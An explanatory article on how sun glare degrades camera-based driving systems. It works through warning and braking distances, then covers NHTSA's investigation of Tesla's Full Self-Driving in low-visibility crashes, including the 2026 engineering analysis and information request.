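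At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a warning 2 seconds before an obstacle leaves 60 metres. The braking formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for stop signs gives a braking distance of 62 metres on dry asphalt at this speed. A driver who reacts in one second has 30 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 78 km/h. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react hits it before braking.

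The table is calculated backwards from a full stop. The detection and reaction times are assumptions, and a driver who has been looking at a phone may need longer.

| Step | Time | Distance, dry road | Distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confirms the glare over 15 frames | 0.5 s | 15 m | 15 m |
| Driver looks up, understands the situation and brakes | 2.5 s | 75 m | 75 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.1 s dry, 12.4 s wet | 62 m | 187 m |
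| Total | 7.1 s dry, 15.4 s wet | 152 m | 277 m |

On a dry road, the warning therefore has to come at least 137 metres before the obstacle, or 4.6 seconds at the original speed, and on a wet road 8.7 seconds before. The system has to warn the driver as soon as it can no longer see far enough ahead, even if the road is empty. If it waits until it has lost sight of something important, much of the warning distance may already be gone.

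A vehicle that slows down automatically does not need the driver to react. Suppose glare reduces the distance at which the camera reliably detects a stationary car to 40 metres, and the system needs half a second to start braking. The vehicle can then stop in time from about 75 km/h on a dry road. Slowing gently from 108 to 75 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes nearly 5 seconds and about 118 metres, so the vehicle should start slowing before the glare reaches full strength.

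A vehicle can often predict glare from the sun because the sun's position is known in advance. Esfahani and Wang describe an earlier method that used satellite positioning, the vehicle's heading and the slope of the road to calculate where the sun would appear in the image. With a map, the vehicle could use the same calculation to predict that the road will turn into a low sun in 300 metres. This method can't predict glare from a glass building's reflection or an oncoming lorry's headlights.

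Stopping completely is the last resort, and it is risky because drivers behind may be dazzled by the same sun and fail to see a car standing in the lane. Pulling over is safer, but the vehicle has to find the hard shoulder with its remaining sensors.

Glare warnings help only if a driver can respond to them. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. If glare blinds its cameras, the Cybercab can't hand control to a passenger, so it has to slow down or stop by itself. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an audit the day service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle, not glare.

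### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects in time that its cameras can't see the road. FSD relies only on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021 and introduced a system for the camera-only version that detects when camera visibility is degraded.

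According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the time that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. This can happen if the software gives a poor radar signal too much weight. But it is a weak argument for removing radar altogether, because radar is most useful when the camera performs worst.

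NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It initially covered four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), FSD was engaged in each crash when the car entered an area of reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it under the federal crash-reporting order until 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

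NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that often precedes a recall. By then the count had risen to nine crashes and still included one death. In the closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

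Given the time limits above, an alert immediately before a crash helps the driver little more than no alert. Engineers still need to know whether the detector missed the glare or recognised it too late. Missed glare calls for better training data or a different measure of image quality, while late recognition calls for a lower threshold or a faster decision.

Tesla analysed whether its update would have changed the outcome and concluded that it "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents". This is a weak claim, because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and by Tesla's own analysis the update might have made no difference in the other six.

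The engineering analysis, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, mainly because it includes newer model years. This is the number of vehicles under investigation, not the number known to have a defect. In the opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA said its concerns also applied to the updated detection system and named six more recent incidents it planned to examine. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

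NHTSA counts glare, fog and airborne dust together in the nine crashes and doesn't give a separate figure for each, so we can't tell from them how dangerous glare is for FSD. Glare and fog may both lower contrast, but fog also hides distant objects from the driver. In glare, the driver can sometimes block the sun with a visor and see more than the camera does.

We can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes because nobody has published how far the cars drove with FSD in such conditions. The rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles if they drove 10 million miles, but 0.09 if they drove 100 million. Judging either rate would also require the rate for human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because limitations in Tesla's internal data and labels prevented a uniform search for them.

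### Photon counting and the July 2026 request

Tesla's main answer to glare is a capability it calls direct photon counting. On an April 2025 earnings call, the company described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA cites the claim without endorsing it, and the agency's published documents contain no technical description or test results.

If photon counting means that the network uses the sensor's readings before the image signal processor changes them, it could help with some kinds of glare by keeping detail that tone mapping and 8-bit rounding discard. But the sensor would also count photons from stray light, and a saturated pixel can't register more light. The claim that photon counting "eliminates" glare is therefore hard to reconcile with how glare forms, at least without a change to the optics.

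On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with replies due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how photon counting works, which vehicles use it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. The letter lists photon counting separately from another update, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so it isn't clear which of the two Tesla meant when it said that three of the nine crashes might have gone differently.

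Several requests cover exactly what one would need to judge a degradation detector:

- the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, then until the alert, and then until the system disengages
- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the threshold for raising an alarm
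- any changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they led to more missed cases

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A silent yellow message is less disturbing when the alarm is false, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss it and lose time needed to take over. The letter notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle.

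Another request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, and its title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla's public statements about these limits are inconsistent. On its website, Tesla requires active supervision and explains in a footnote that FSD doesn't make the car autonomous. But when someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla has claimed that it can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA lists fifteen such examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

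The letter also requests the monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode. This would provide a crash rate for FSD overall, but not for glare, because the request doesn't separate the miles by visibility. The mileage data would also start too late to cover the fatal crash of November 2023. To calculate a rate for glare, Tesla would have to use the time, position and heading of each car to estimate how many miles it drove towards a low sun, and then check the images for actual glare.

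Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have announced a reply, a recall or a decision to close the case by early October 2026.
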